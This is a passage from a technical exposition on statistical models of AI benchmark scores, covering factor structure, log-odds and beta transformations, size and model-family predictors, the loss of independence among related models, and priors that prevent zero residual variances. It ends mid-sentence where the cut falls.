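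Hardy and colleagues compared six structures using answers to individual questions, repeating the analysis on 400 random samples of questions. More flexible models fitted better, with a median CFI of 0.70 for one factor, 0.80 for the bifactor model and 0.86 for a bifactor model whose narrower factors could correlate. None of them reached the conventional threshold of 0.95. Of the three, the most flexible model predicted held-out answers worst, with a median AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.87 for one factor and 0.91 for the bifactor model. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one, and guessing would score 0.5.

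The flexible models also kept much of their good fit when Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the questions between benchmarks, so good fit is weak evidence that the groups are real. In the bifactor model, the narrower factors for four of the six benchmarks had reliabilities below 0.3, even with thousands of systems. Hardy and colleagues add that bifactor models are known to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has studied whether they do so for AI systems.

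Their preferred bifactor model is compatible with using a one-factor model for benchmark scores. Each of their narrower factors belongs to one benchmark, so averaging all the questions in a benchmark into one score merges the narrower factor and the question noise into a single residual. This gives a one-factor model of the scores. An analyst with only one score per benchmark could not estimate the narrower factors separately.

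### Why the number of factors varies

Part of the disagreement comes from the counting rules. An eigenvalue measures the variance along one direction in the data, in units of one standardised benchmark's variance. Kaiser's rule, which Maimon and colleagues used together with the 85% threshold, keeps every direction with an eigenvalue above 1. In small tables, this keeps too many directions. With six systems and eight benchmarks, at most five eigenvalues are nonzero and they add up to eight, so their average is at least 1.6 even in a table of random numbers.

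Parallel analysis corrects for this by comparing each eigenvalue with those from random data of the same shape. It suggested one factor for Ilić and Gignac, yet a one-factor model fitted their data badly. These results are compatible because parallel analysis counts the factors that stand out from noise, while fit indices also worsen with small leftover correlations, such as those between two history tests. Ilić and Gignac note that parallel analysis gives the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases.

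Whether the factors are allowed to correlate also matters. Maimon and colleagues required their eight factors to be uncorrelated, which spreads any general capability across all eight. Their solution was stable when they removed 30% of the systems, but some of the factors are weakly defined. For example, the one they call social and ethical judgment has no loading above 0.38. The average of the eight factor scores had a correlation of 0.73 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers, for the 13 systems on both lists. A plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation, about 0.86.

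The choice of benchmarks can create or remove a factor. Burnell and colleagues found a factor for next-word prediction only because their data included tests of how well a system predicts ordinary text. Ten popular benchmarks may likewise look one-dimensional because they resemble each other. When the 156-system team gave visual puzzles to ten newer systems, the puzzle scores correlated at only 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks, but with so few systems the interval around that figure runs from about −0.57 to 0.68.

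The choice of systems matters as much. If all loadings are 0.9, benchmarks correlate at 0.81 when the standard deviation of capability is 1. Among frontier systems with half that spread, the same benchmarks would correlate at only 0.52, because the residuals stay the same size. Tables that mix tiny and huge systems therefore make the general factor look stronger than it will be in a comparison of six systems of similar capability.

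A second dimension may then reflect who built the systems. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmarks that capture the most variance, to the data behind Epoch's capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The first component had positive weights on all the benchmarks and captured about half the variance. The second was only borderline distinguishable from noise. It had positive weights on tests of operating a computer and doing office tasks, and negative weights on vision tests and the hardest maths. The five systems scoring highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five scoring lowest were all from OpenAI.

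Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence that general capability is partly "contingent", meaning that developers may be improving many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. If capability were instead "deep", one underlying ability would drive performance on everything. Benchmarks would correlate strongly in either case, so finding a single factor does not show which is true. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores from similar systems, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

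For a table of six systems, one factor is the best starting point. Larger tables consistently show a strong shared dimension, while the narrower factors change from study to study. If two benchmarks clearly overlap, the analyst can average them or allow their residuals to correlate, which adds one parameter. A bifactor model is still a useful check. If the general scores change a lot when narrower factors are added, the ranking depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with the data.

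### Percentages, log-odds and curves

In the one-factor equation, the expected score is a linear function of capability. In the invented table, maths averages 63.5% and rises by about 14 points per unit of capability, so a system three units above average would have an expected score of about 106%.

A less obvious problem is that straight lines can create false factors. Imagine five systems that differ only in general capability, an easy benchmark and a hard one, with no noise at all:

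| Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 50.0% | 0.2% |
| −1 | 81.8% | 1.1% |
| 0 | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 98.9% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 50.0% |

A single ability determines every score in this table, but the two columns correlate at only 0.58 because the easy test separates the weak systems and the hard test separates the strong ones. A linear model would treat the mismatch as residual variance. With several easy and several hard benchmarks, it would produce one factor for the easy benchmarks and another for the hard ones, although the systems have only one ability.

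Log-odds remove the problem here. For a proportion *p* they are

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41 in log-odds, and a rise from 95% to 99% is 1.65. In the invented table above, the log-odds of both benchmarks rise by exactly 1.5 per unit of capability, so they correlate perfectly. The simplest remedy is therefore to convert every percentage to log-odds and fit the usual linear model. The table's scores run from 22% to 84%, where the conversion is closer to linear, but a one-point rise at 84% still changes the log-odds almost twice as much as a one-point rise at 50%.

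Converting scores to log-odds causes problems near 0 and 100%. With 100 questions, the standard error from question noise is 0.20 in log-odds at a score of 50% and 0.71 at 98%, so a model that gives all systems the same residual variance would give too much weight to a 98% score. Scores of exactly 0 or 100% have infinite log-odds. A common fix is to add half a right answer and half a wrong one, but the log-odds of a perfect score then depend on the test's length: 5.3 with 100 questions and 7.6 with 1,000. With only six systems, one such value could largely determine a loading estimate.

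A beta distribution avoids some of these problems. It describes proportions between 0 and 1, and its variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where μ is the expected score and φ is a precision parameter. The analyst models the log-odds of μ as a linear function of capability. If φ is 24, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50% and 2.8 points at 98%, so the errors shrink near the limits, as they should. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% still need special treatment. An estimate of φ that grows without limit signals the same problem as a negative residual variance, which cannot occur in this model.

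An item response curve starts from the difficulty of the test:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(ηᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here bⱼ is the capability at which a system is expected to score 50%, and aⱼ is the steepness of the curve. The log-odds of the expected score are aⱼηᵢ − aⱼbⱼ, a straight line with loading aⱼ and intercept −aⱼbⱼ. The item response curve and the log-odds model therefore describe the same relation between capability and expected score and differ only in how they treat the errors.

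The curve extends easily to tests with a floor above 0% or a ceiling below 100%. Guessing gives 25% on a four-option test, and if 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect system may score only 95%. A score of 92% on such a test is 67 points above the floor, out of a possible 70. Its log-odds are 3.1 on that range, compared with 2.4 on the usual range of 0 to 100%. Six systems are too few to estimate the floor and ceiling reliably, so the analyst should fix them from the design of the test or an audit of its answers.

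Raw percentages are defensible and easy to explain if every score lies between about 20% and 80%. If some scores fall outside that range, log-odds or a beta distribution is safer. When the analyst knows how many questions each system answered, it is better still to model the number of correct answers directly.

### Questions or whole benchmarks

Counts of correct answers can be modeled with the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes in *n* independent attempts. It needs no correction at the ends of the scale and gives long tests more weight than short ones. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that the UK AI Security Institute built around this distribution. Its models are hierarchical, with questions grouped into benchmarks and benchmarks into domains such as coding, and each level has its own distribution.

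The main gain is partial pooling, in which each estimate draws on related results. Suppose a system gets 8 of 10 questions right on a new coding test, while related tests suggest a score near 60%. In log-odds, the new result is 1.39 with a standard error of 0.79, and the estimate from the related tests is 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Weighting each by one over its variance gives 0.69, or about 67%, with a 95% interval from roughly 46% to 82%. The ten questions alone would give 80%, with a conventional interval from 55% to 105%.

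In one of Luettgau and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. An average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them were reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains.

The amount of pooling also depends on the prior. In that example, the prior for the spread between domains had a scale of only 0.1 in log-odds, but the estimates for the two domains were still 1.8 apart because the data included thousands of questions. With 20 questions per domain, the same prior would have pulled the two estimates most of the way together.

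Small benchmarks also need better error bars. The usual ones rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this works with thousands of questions but usually produces error bars that are far too narrow on small, specialised benchmarks. They recommend Bayesian and other alternatives. For example, if a system gets 10 out of 10, the usual standard error is zero, while a Bayesian calculation that starts with all success rates equally likely gives a 95% interval from 72% to 99.8%.

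These methods improve the estimates of the scores in the table but do not add more systems. Luettgau and colleagues use "fewer than 20 data points" to mean answers or repeated attempts within an evaluation. Their worked examples on question-answering benchmarks use one or two systems, which is enough to estimate how well each system performs but not to estimate loadings.

Modelling every question separately makes the shortage worse. An item response model that gives each of 1,000 questions its own difficulty and steepness has 2,000 parameters for the questions, and six systems provide only six right-or-wrong answers per question. A question that all six systems get right cannot help rank them. Drawing the parameters from a common distribution for each benchmark could make them manageable, but then the benchmark totals already contain most of the useful information.

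The question counts still do something valuable for the factor model, because they separate question noise from lasting differences between systems. A suitable model for six systems is

correctᵢⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

logit(pᵢⱼ) = νⱼ + λⱼηᵢ + uᵢⱼ

where nⱼ is the number of questions and uᵢⱼ is the system's particular strength or weakness on benchmark *j*, with variance θⱼ across systems. In this version θⱼ no longer includes question noise, which the binomial part supplies. The total noise therefore cannot fall to zero even if θⱼ does, and no single benchmark can determine the ranking with an error bar of zero width. The binomial formula somewhat overstates the noise when all systems answer the same fixed questions, because some questions are easy for everyone and others hard for everyone.

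Leaving out uᵢⱼ would be a serious mistake. With 1,000 questions and a score of 60%, question noise is about 0.06 in log-odds. A particular strength of 0.3, worth about seven points, is more than four times as large, and without uᵢⱼ the model could fit it only as general capability or extremely unlikely luck. But the size of these strengths is hard to estimate. Even if the analyst knew all six values of uᵢⱼ on a benchmark exactly, the 95% interval for their standard deviation would run from 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate, and more questions would not narrow it.

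## Adding size, release date and model family as predictors

A factor model estimates capability from scores alone, but evaluators often know other things about a system, such as how large it is, when it came out and who built it. A structural equation model (SEM) can use this information by adding a structural part to the measurement model. With one predictor, this part is

ηᵢ = γxᵢ + ζᵢ

Here xᵢ is the logarithm of either the system's size (the number of adjustable weights in its network) or its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Analysts use logarithms because performance tends to improve by similar amounts with each tenfold increase in size or compute. The coefficient γ is the expected rise in capability per unit of x. The remainder ζᵢ is the part of capability that x does not predict, and its variance is 1 − γ²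 if capability has variance 1.

Suppose γ is 0.7, the correlation that Burnell and colleagues found between log size and their comprehension factor. Before any testing, a plain factor model puts a new system at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the system is one unit larger than average, the SEM puts it at 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Once scores arrive, they add to this information:

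Var(ηᵢ | scores, xᵢ) = 1 / (1/(1 − γ²) + Σⱼ λⱼ²/θⱼ)

The table applies this formula with known loadings. Its last column compares two systems with identical scores, one a unit above average size and the other a unit below.

| Tests taken | Standard deviation without size | Standard deviation with size | Gap in estimated capability due to size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.40 |
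| One benchmark, loading 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Four benchmarks, loadings 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Size is most useful as a predictor for a system with few test results, but the estimate then partly reflects size itself. If a developer made a small system as good as a large one, its estimate would be too low. Once a system has results on four good benchmarks, adding size changes the estimate only slightly and makes it barely more precise.

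The value of γ also has to come from outside a small score table, because an observed correlation of 0.7 across six systems has a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.96.

### Is the general factor just size?

Kearns argues that the factors found by plain factor models of AI systems mostly reflect size. Size is a design parameter that predicts a system's results on nearly every test, and the dominant factors correlate with it. Psychologists did not face this problem because people have no such parameter. Kearns suspects that leaving size out of a model's variables produces a factor that is a proxy for it, and concludes that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is "best explained as a proxy for model scale".

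Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes each factor depend on log size plus a remainder. The data are 4,395 systems from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with sizes from under 1 billion to over 140 billion weights, and their scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). This is a set of reasoning and language puzzles, such as detecting sarcasm or tracking shuffled objects. Parallel analysis suggested five factors. Kearns fitted four exploratory models, with and without size, on raw scores and on log-odds corrected for guessing. The log-odds versions fitted better:

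| Fit on log-odds | Factors only | Factors predicted by size |
|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 222,703 | 219,439 |

AIC and BIC reward a model for making the data probable and penalise extra parameters. Kearns gives these two indices the most weight and prefers the model that includes size. The other two indices are slightly worse for that model, probably because it also has to reproduce the correlation between size and each of the 19 tasks.

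The improvement in AIC is weak evidence that the general factor is a proxy for size. Log-likelihood rises by about 1,650 for five extra coefficients, which is roughly what one would expect if size shared half its variance with the best weighted sum of the 19 tasks. The comparison therefore mainly confirms that size predicts scores, which defenders of a general factor already accept. Model fit also cannot show that size is causally prior to the factor, because in a one-factor model, including size as a predictor with coefficient γ implies exactly the same correlations as including it as a ninth benchmark with loading γ.

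Kearns also points out that the dominant factor disappeared in the structured model. In the raw-score model without size, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the factors account for. In the structured model, the three largest explained 41%, 36% and 14%. But the structured model converts scores to log-odds as well as adding size. The log-odds model without size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so converting to log-odds split the factor and adding size made almost no difference.

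A simpler check, used in Kearns's preliminary analysis, is to predict scores on each task from size and then correlate the residuals. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. Size therefore explains some of the correlation between tasks, but most of it remains among systems of the same size.

### Predicting tasks the model has not seen

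Kearns's second experiment uses observational scaling laws as the rival. A scaling law is a formula that predicts performance from training resources, and it normally applies to one family of systems, such as the small, medium and large versions of Llama 2. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, wanted one that works across families. They ran a principal component analysis on the benchmark scores of 77 systems from 21 families and used the first three components as measures of capability. For each component they assume

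capability = θ_f × log(compute) + ν_f

where the slope θ_f and the constant ν_f belong to family *f*. Families may thus differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. An S-shaped curve then predicts performance on a new task from the components. With it, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's results on tasks for autonomous agents using only weaker systems.

Principal components have no residual variances, so the quirks of individual benchmarks end up in the capability estimates. Kearns expected this to hurt predictions on new tasks. To test this, Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the systems' capabilities from the other 18. A regression fitted to the lowest-scoring 80% of systems then predicted the top 20%'s scores on the left-out task. The table gives the mean squared error on the transformed scale, averaged over tasks.

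| Method | Lowest 80% (used for fitting) | Top 20% (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

The structured model predicted the top systems better than the principal components did on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not significant (p = 0.637). That test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated. A paired test, which compares the methods task by task and is more sensitive, gives a p-value of about 0.18. One task, on reasoning about sequences of events, accounts for 70% of the difference. Without it, the average error is 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for the principal components. The structured model also used log-odds, while the principal components used raw scores. Any advantage could therefore come from the conversion to log-odds or the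 residual variances rather than from size.

### If scale causes capability

Defenders of a plain factor can reply to Kearns that if size makes systems more capable, a good measure of capability should rise with size. Children's vocabulary scores rise steeply with age, but that doesn't mean a vocabulary test measures only age.

Kearns's own results support this reply. Predictions from size alone had about three times the error of the structured model and more than twice that of the principal components, so both sets of capability estimates must contain information beyond size that carries over to new tasks. The dominant factor in the raw-score model shared only 47% of its variance with size. Ruan and colleagues found that their first component rose almost linearly with log compute within each family (R² above 0.9), but along different lines for different families. A measure of capability should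 reflect such differences in how efficiently families use compute, which a pure proxy for compute could not do.

This reply is incomplete because many things grow with size, including how much test material a system can memorise. In a table that mixes tiny and huge systems, a factor could reflect any of them. Separating them requires comparing systems of similar size, and a few frontier systems may be closer in size than the systems on a leaderboard.

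The two models also have different uses. An evaluator who wants to know how capable a system is needs the whole factor, η. The remainder, ζ, measures how capable the system is for its size, which is more useful for judging a training method.

### A scaling model with a term for each family

In December 2025, a group of statisticians published a model that combines size with family differences. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, write a system's abilities as

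ability = family effect + β₁ log(size) + β₂ log(tokens) + β₃ log(size) × log(tokens)

Tokens are the word fragments in the training data. Each family has its own effect, but all families share the same coefficients. Scores follow a beta distribution with a floor for guessing. The data cover 12 benchmarks from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 168 systems from 75 families in the first version and 216 systems from 146 families in the second.

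Cai and colleagues chose four abilities and tied each to one benchmark. The abilities scale differently (standard errors in brackets):

| Ability | log(size) | log(tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.43 (0.07) | 0.77 (0.10) |
| Instruction following | 0.19 (0.05) | 0.32 (0.09) |
| Common sense | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.38 (0.09) |
| Logic and language | 0.66 (0.08) | 0.45 (0.12) |

Mathematics scores depend more on the amount of training data, while common-sense scores depend more on model size. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so using log compute as the only predictor forces log size and log tokens to have equal coefficients. This would underestimate the mathematics score of a small system trained on a lot of text.

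The model also gives prediction intervals for the scores of untested systems. Cai and colleagues withheld six systems, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and kept smaller systems from the same families in the data. Nearly all the 95% intervals contained the actual scores, and most were narrow. The exceptions were on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, where performance does not rise consistently with size.

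Unlike Kearns's model, this one has no residual term for individual systems, so two systems from one family with the same size and the same amount of training data must have exactly the same abilities. The model treats any difference in their scores as independent noise on each benchmark. That is a poor assumption for a frontier release that improved through better training at the same size. The standard errors are also reliable only when there are many families, because the theorem behind them assumes that the number of families grows while the number of systems in each stays fixed.

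### Why relatives are not independent

Systems from one family share training data, methods and sometimes weights, so a second member of a family tells the analyst less than a system from a new one. The design effect measures this loss. If each family has *m* systems and the correlation between relatives is ρ, the variance of an average across systems is larger than it would be with independent systems by a factor of

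1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 12 systems in three families of four and a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.1, so the 12 systems carry about as much information as 12/3.1 ≈ 4 independent ones. Adding more systems to these families would help little, because the equivalent number of independent systems cannot exceed 3/0.7 ≈ 4.3 however many are added.

Loadings depend on correlations between benchmarks, for which the loss of effective sample size is a little smaller. If ρ is the same for every benchmark, ρ² = 0.49 replaces ρ in the formula, and the 12 systems are equivalent to about 4.9 independent ones. An observed correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% interval from 0.67 to 0.97 with 12 independent systems, but from roughly 0.05 to 0.99 with 4.9.

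A correlation of 0.7 between relatives is plausible for broad reasoning tests. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for four base systems, which are networks trained on general text before any fine-tuning (further training for particular uses). It gives scores for each system untouched, fine-tuned on instruction following, and averaged over its public instruction-tuned versions. On BBH, a broad reasoning test, the correlation between forms of the same base is about 0.8. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, it is near zero, because fine-tuning changes those scores far more than the choice of base does. These values are rough because they come from only twelve rows, but the design effect clearly varies between benchmarks.

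It can be hard to tell which systems are related. Jin and colleagues found that the leaderboard often listed another fine-tuned system as a system's base, and they could trace only 3,360 of 4,576 systems to a known base. Statistical tests can help when the weights are public. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) applies such tests to 21 systems that share a 7-billion-weight architecture and descend from six systems trained from scratch. The tests distinguished related from unrelated pairs with high power.

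### Giving each family its own term

The usual remedy is to split the remainder into a part that relatives share and a part that belongs to each system:

ηᵢ = γxᵢ + u_f + ζᵢ

where u_f is the effect of family *f*. If u has variance τ² and ζ has variance ψ, the correlation between relatives after allowing for size is τ²/(τ² + ψ). Linguists face the same problem, since related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. In *Computational Typology* (2025), a model of word endings and prepositions with both a family-level and a language-level part fitted far better than one that treated languages as independent, with a log Bayes factor of about 170. (A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the data.)

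A family term correctly widens the error bars on averages and loadings. It also helps predict the capability of new releases before they are tested. If ρ is 0.7 and the analyst knows the capability of four earlier members exactly, the standard deviation for an untested fifth is 0.61 instead of 1. The prior can also include an expected improvement from each release in a family to the next.

Three families, however, provide little information about how much families differ. Even if the analyst knew all three family effects exactly, the 95% interval for their standard deviation would run from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate, so the prior largely determines the result. A single family term also accounts only for differences in general capability. If one developer's systems are all unusually good at office work, their residuals on the office-work benchmark will still be correlated.

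Jin and colleagues go further than adding a family term and treat the shared base as a common cause of all the capabilities of the systems fine-tuned from it. Suppose a base system is good at both maths and science because of its original training data, and developers release 50 fine-tuned versions. All 50 will tend to do well on both, so the two benchmarks will correlate across the leaderboard even if no fine-tuning method improved both. An analyst who pools every system could mistake the effect of the shared base for a link between the two abilities.

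Jin and colleagues therefore analysed the descendants of each base separately. For five of the eight most common bases, the first three principal components spanned almost the same space. The other three bases differed clearly from these five, which is a problem for a model that uses the same loadings for every system. They then looked for independent sources of variation within each base, and for a single causal order of capabilities that would fit several bases. Four bases fitted a chain that runs from general problem-solving to instruction following and then to advanced mathematics. The general capability at the start of the chain tracked the compute used in the original training most closely.

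Their fine-tuning experiment gives mixed support for the second link. Training Qwen2.5-7B on instruction following raised its IFEval score from 33% to 50% and its score on hard maths problems from 23% to 28%. The same training raised Llama-3-8B's IFEval score from 12% to 50% but left its maths score at 5%. Jin and colleagues limit their causal conclusions to the four base models. Their method also needs many models derived from each base, which a table of a few frontier systems lacks.

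### Closed systems of unknown size

Many frontier developers do not publish the size or training compute of their systems. The analyst can then use an outside estimate of compute, use the release date, or leave predictors out.

Estimates of compute are useful, but their errors make the relation between compute and capability look weaker than it is. Suppose true compute varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a base-10 log scale, about a factor of three, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of two. A true γ of 0.7 would then appear as about 0.6. A Bayesian model can avoid this by treating true compute as another unknown and the published estimate as a noisy measurement of it. If the published estimate was based partly on benchmark results, though, the model would count those results twice. Training compute also cannot explain why one system scores differently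 at different reasoning settings.

Release dates are public and exact, but they only capture the general pace of progress. A small system and a flagship released in the same week would start with the same expected capability. Using dates also builds a trend into the estimates, so an evaluator could not fairly use those estimates to test whether progress is speeding up.

For a closed system with scores on several good benchmarks, it is usually best to leave predictors out. In the first table, even a strong predictor would narrow the error bar only from 0.24 to 0.23. Epoch AI's capability index also uses only scores. Ruan and colleagues' method works without published compute too, and it can express the result as the amount of compute a Llama 2 system would need to perform equally well. Predictors are more useful when a system has only one or two scores, and the evaluator should then report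 the estimate both with and without predictors.

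## Setting priors that carry information

With only six systems, any prior will affect the estimates. The priors on the residual variances need the most care, because Heywood cases arise there and a prior that looks neutral can be the worst choice.

### Why the "uninformative" prior fails

Analysts who want to add no information about a variance θ traditionally use a prior proportional to 1/θ. This prior gives equal weight to every tenfold range, so a residual variance between 0.001 and 0.01 is as plausible beforehand as one between 0.1 and 1. It is usually harmless in ordinary regression, where the predictors are observed. A line almost never passes exactly through every point, so the likelihood (how probable the observed scores are under given parameter values) falls to zero as the residual variance approaches zero.

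In a factor model the predictor is unobserved, so the factor can coincide exactly with the scores on benchmark 1 and leave that benchmark with no residual. The likelihood does not rule this out. With one factor, the determinant of the model's covariance matrix is

|Σ| = θ₁θ₂…θₚ × (1 + λ₁²/θ₁ + … + λₚ²/θₚ)

As θ₁ goes to zero, this tends to λ₁²θ₂…θₚ, which is positive. The inverse of Σ stays finite too, so the likelihood tends to a positive constant *c*. Multiplying by the prior gives a posterior density of about c/θ₁ near zero. The area under that curve between a tiny value ε and a small value δ is

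c × ln(δ/ε)

which grows without limit as ε goes to zero. The posterior therefore piles up at θ₁ = 0 and is not a proper probability distribution. Adding systems can make *c* smaller, but any positive constant times infinity is still infinite. In practice, a sampler may produce sensible values for thousands of steps and then fall into the spike at zero, where benchmark 1 alone determines the ranking.

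Frühwirth-Schnatter, Hosszejni and Lopes (2023), in *Sparse Bayesian factor analysis when the number of factors is unknown*, also reject 1/θ, but for a different reason. They start from the inequality

θⱼ ≤ 1/(Σ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ

The right-hand side is the variance left in benchmark *j* after predicting it from all the other benchmarks. Those benchmarks are noisy measures of the factor, so they cannot predict benchmark *j* better than the factor itself does. The limit above explains why residual variances near zero are a problem, while this inequality puts a ceiling on the residual variance that is useful for choosing a better prior.

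### The inverse-gamma prior

The usual remedy is an inverse-gamma prior, whose density is proportional to

θ^−(a+1) × exp(−b/θ)

The exponential term shrinks fast enough near zero to remove the spike, so the density goes to zero there. The shape *a* controls how concentrated the prior is. The mean is b/(a − 1).

The shape parameter strongly affects how much probability the prior puts on residual variances near zero. Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues typically set it to 2.5, and they reject an earlier choice of 1.1 because it allows values too close to zero. With a prior mean of 0.20, the probability of a residual variance below 0.02 is 41% for a shape of 1.1 and about 1 in 70,000 for a shape of 2.5.

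The most common choice for the scale *b* is one fixed value for all benchmarks. Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues also describe a separate scale for each benchmark, chosen so that the prior mean equals the ceiling. For eight benchmarks, each with a loading of 0.9, the ceiling is 0.22 and *b* is 0.32. About 30% of this prior still lies above the ceiling. A smaller *b* would reduce that share but also bias the residual variances downwards.

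Calculating the ceiling requires an estimate of Σ⁻¹, but the sample covariance matrix has no inverse when benchmarks outnumber systems. Frühwirth-Schnatter and Lopes (2018) solve this in *Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis when the Number of Factors is Unknown*, an earlier version of the work, by averaging the sample matrix with a matrix chosen beforehand. For standardised scores they suggest the identity matrix, in which all benchmarks are uncorrelated.

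With six systems, the result depends heavily on the weights in that average. If every pair of the eight benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8, equal weights would reduce it to 0.4 and raise the prior mean from 0.23 to 0.67. A fixed *b* is easier to defend for a table this small, and it avoids using the same scores in both the prior and the likelihood.

Frühwirth-Schnatter and Lopes report that their prior usually gives each residual variance a posterior with a single peak. They want to avoid a second peak at zero, which they call the Bayesian analogue of the Heywood problem. Their examples used monthly exchange rates over eight years and monthly share returns over twenty years, so they had far more observations than an evaluator with six systems.

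The idea of using a prior to keep variances positive is about fifty years old. Martin and McDonald (1975), in *Bayesian Estimation in Unrestricted Factor Analysis*, found that their procedure avoided inadmissible variances and was fairly insensitive to some changes in the prior's shape. Later authors disagree about which prior Martin and McDonald used. Sterzinger and colleagues describe it as nearly uniform but falling to zero at a variance of zero, while Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues cite the paper for the prior 1/θ. The first description fits Martin and McDonald's results better, since 1/θ would pull estimates towards zero. In 1981, Sik-Yum Lee studied several informative priors for confirmatory models, some designed to prevent Heywood cases.

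### How much of the answer comes from the prior

Suppose the analyst knows every system's capability and the benchmark's loading, so that the residuals can be calculated directly. If *n* systems have an average squared residual of s², an inverse-gamma prior gives an inverse-gamma posterior with mean

(b + ns²/2) / (a − 1 + n/2)

Take a prior with a = 2.5 and b = 0.3 on standardised scores. Its mean is 0.20, and its middle 95% runs from 0.05 to 0.72. Now suppose the residuals alone give an estimate of 0.01, close to a Heywood case:

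| Systems | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.073 | 0.030 to 0.173 |
| 29 | 0.028 | 0.017 to 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.012 to 0.020 |
| 591 | 0.011 | 0.010 to 0.012 |

With six systems, the prior removes the Heywood case but also largely determines the posterior. The posterior mean is seven times the estimate from the residuals, and the credible interval excludes that estimate. Halving *b*, which gives a prior mean of 0.10, would lower the posterior mean to 0.040, and doubling *b* would raise it to 0.14.

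This prior has a large effect, even though it counts for only as much as three systems in the average, because it all but rules out residual variances near zero. It gives a residual variance below 0.01 a probability of about one in 80 billion. It is therefore unsuitable for any benchmark that the analyst thinks tracks the factor almost perfectly, as ARC seemed to on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

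The choice also changes the ranking. In the earlier example with four benchmarks, a residual variance of 0.01 gives benchmark 1 a weight of 0.88 in a system's factor score, and the score has a standard deviation of 0.09. With a residual variance of 0.073, the weight is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.19. The second result is more cautious, but six systems are too few to show that it is more accurate.

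In practice, the capabilities and loadings are also unknown, so the scores contain less information about each residual variance than this calculation suggests, and the prior matters more. An evaluator therefore needs a reason for the prior that someone else can check.

### Test noise as a lower limit

The best reason comes from the design of the test. A residual variance includes question noise, and the analyst can estimate that noise without assuming anything about how capabilities are related. If a system gets a share *p* of *N* questions right, the standard error of its score is

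√(p(1 − p)/N)

With 198 questions and 85% correct, the standard error of a score is 2.5 percentage points. If the systems' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, noise makes up 2.5²/5², or about a quarter, of the variance between them. The standardised residual variance then could not be as low as 0.01, and the loading could not be much above 0.86. With a standard deviation of 15 points, noise would be only about 3% of the variance. The lower limit on residual variance therefore matters most for frontier systems with similar scores.

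However, all systems usually answer the same questions, and the formula then overstates the noise because a hard set lowers every system's score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise from data noise. Prediction noise is the variation in a system's answers when it is rerun on the same question. Data noise is the variation that comes from which questions were drawn.

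Comparing many pairs of systems, Wang found a rule of thumb that holds on most benchmarks. The standard error of the difference between two systems that answer the same questions once each is about

√(p(1 − p)/N)

Having the two systems answer the same questions, rather than separate sets, halves the variance of the difference. This reduces the share of noise in the example from about 26% to 13%.

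Only the prediction noise gives a strict lower limit, because if a system reliably gets certain questions right, this might reflect general capability, and rerunning the test would not change it. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, Wang found that the standard error from data noise between two systems was typically less than half that from prediction noise, so prediction noise typically made up at least four-fifths of the variance of the difference. If the same were true in the example, the lower limit would be about 0.10.

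Averaging repeated runs lowers the limit further. With ten runs per system, prediction noise would account for only about 0.01 of the variance. An evaluator should therefore take into account the number of runs behind each published score and, if possible, estimate the prediction noise from the spread of those runs.

To include this information in the model, the analyst can write

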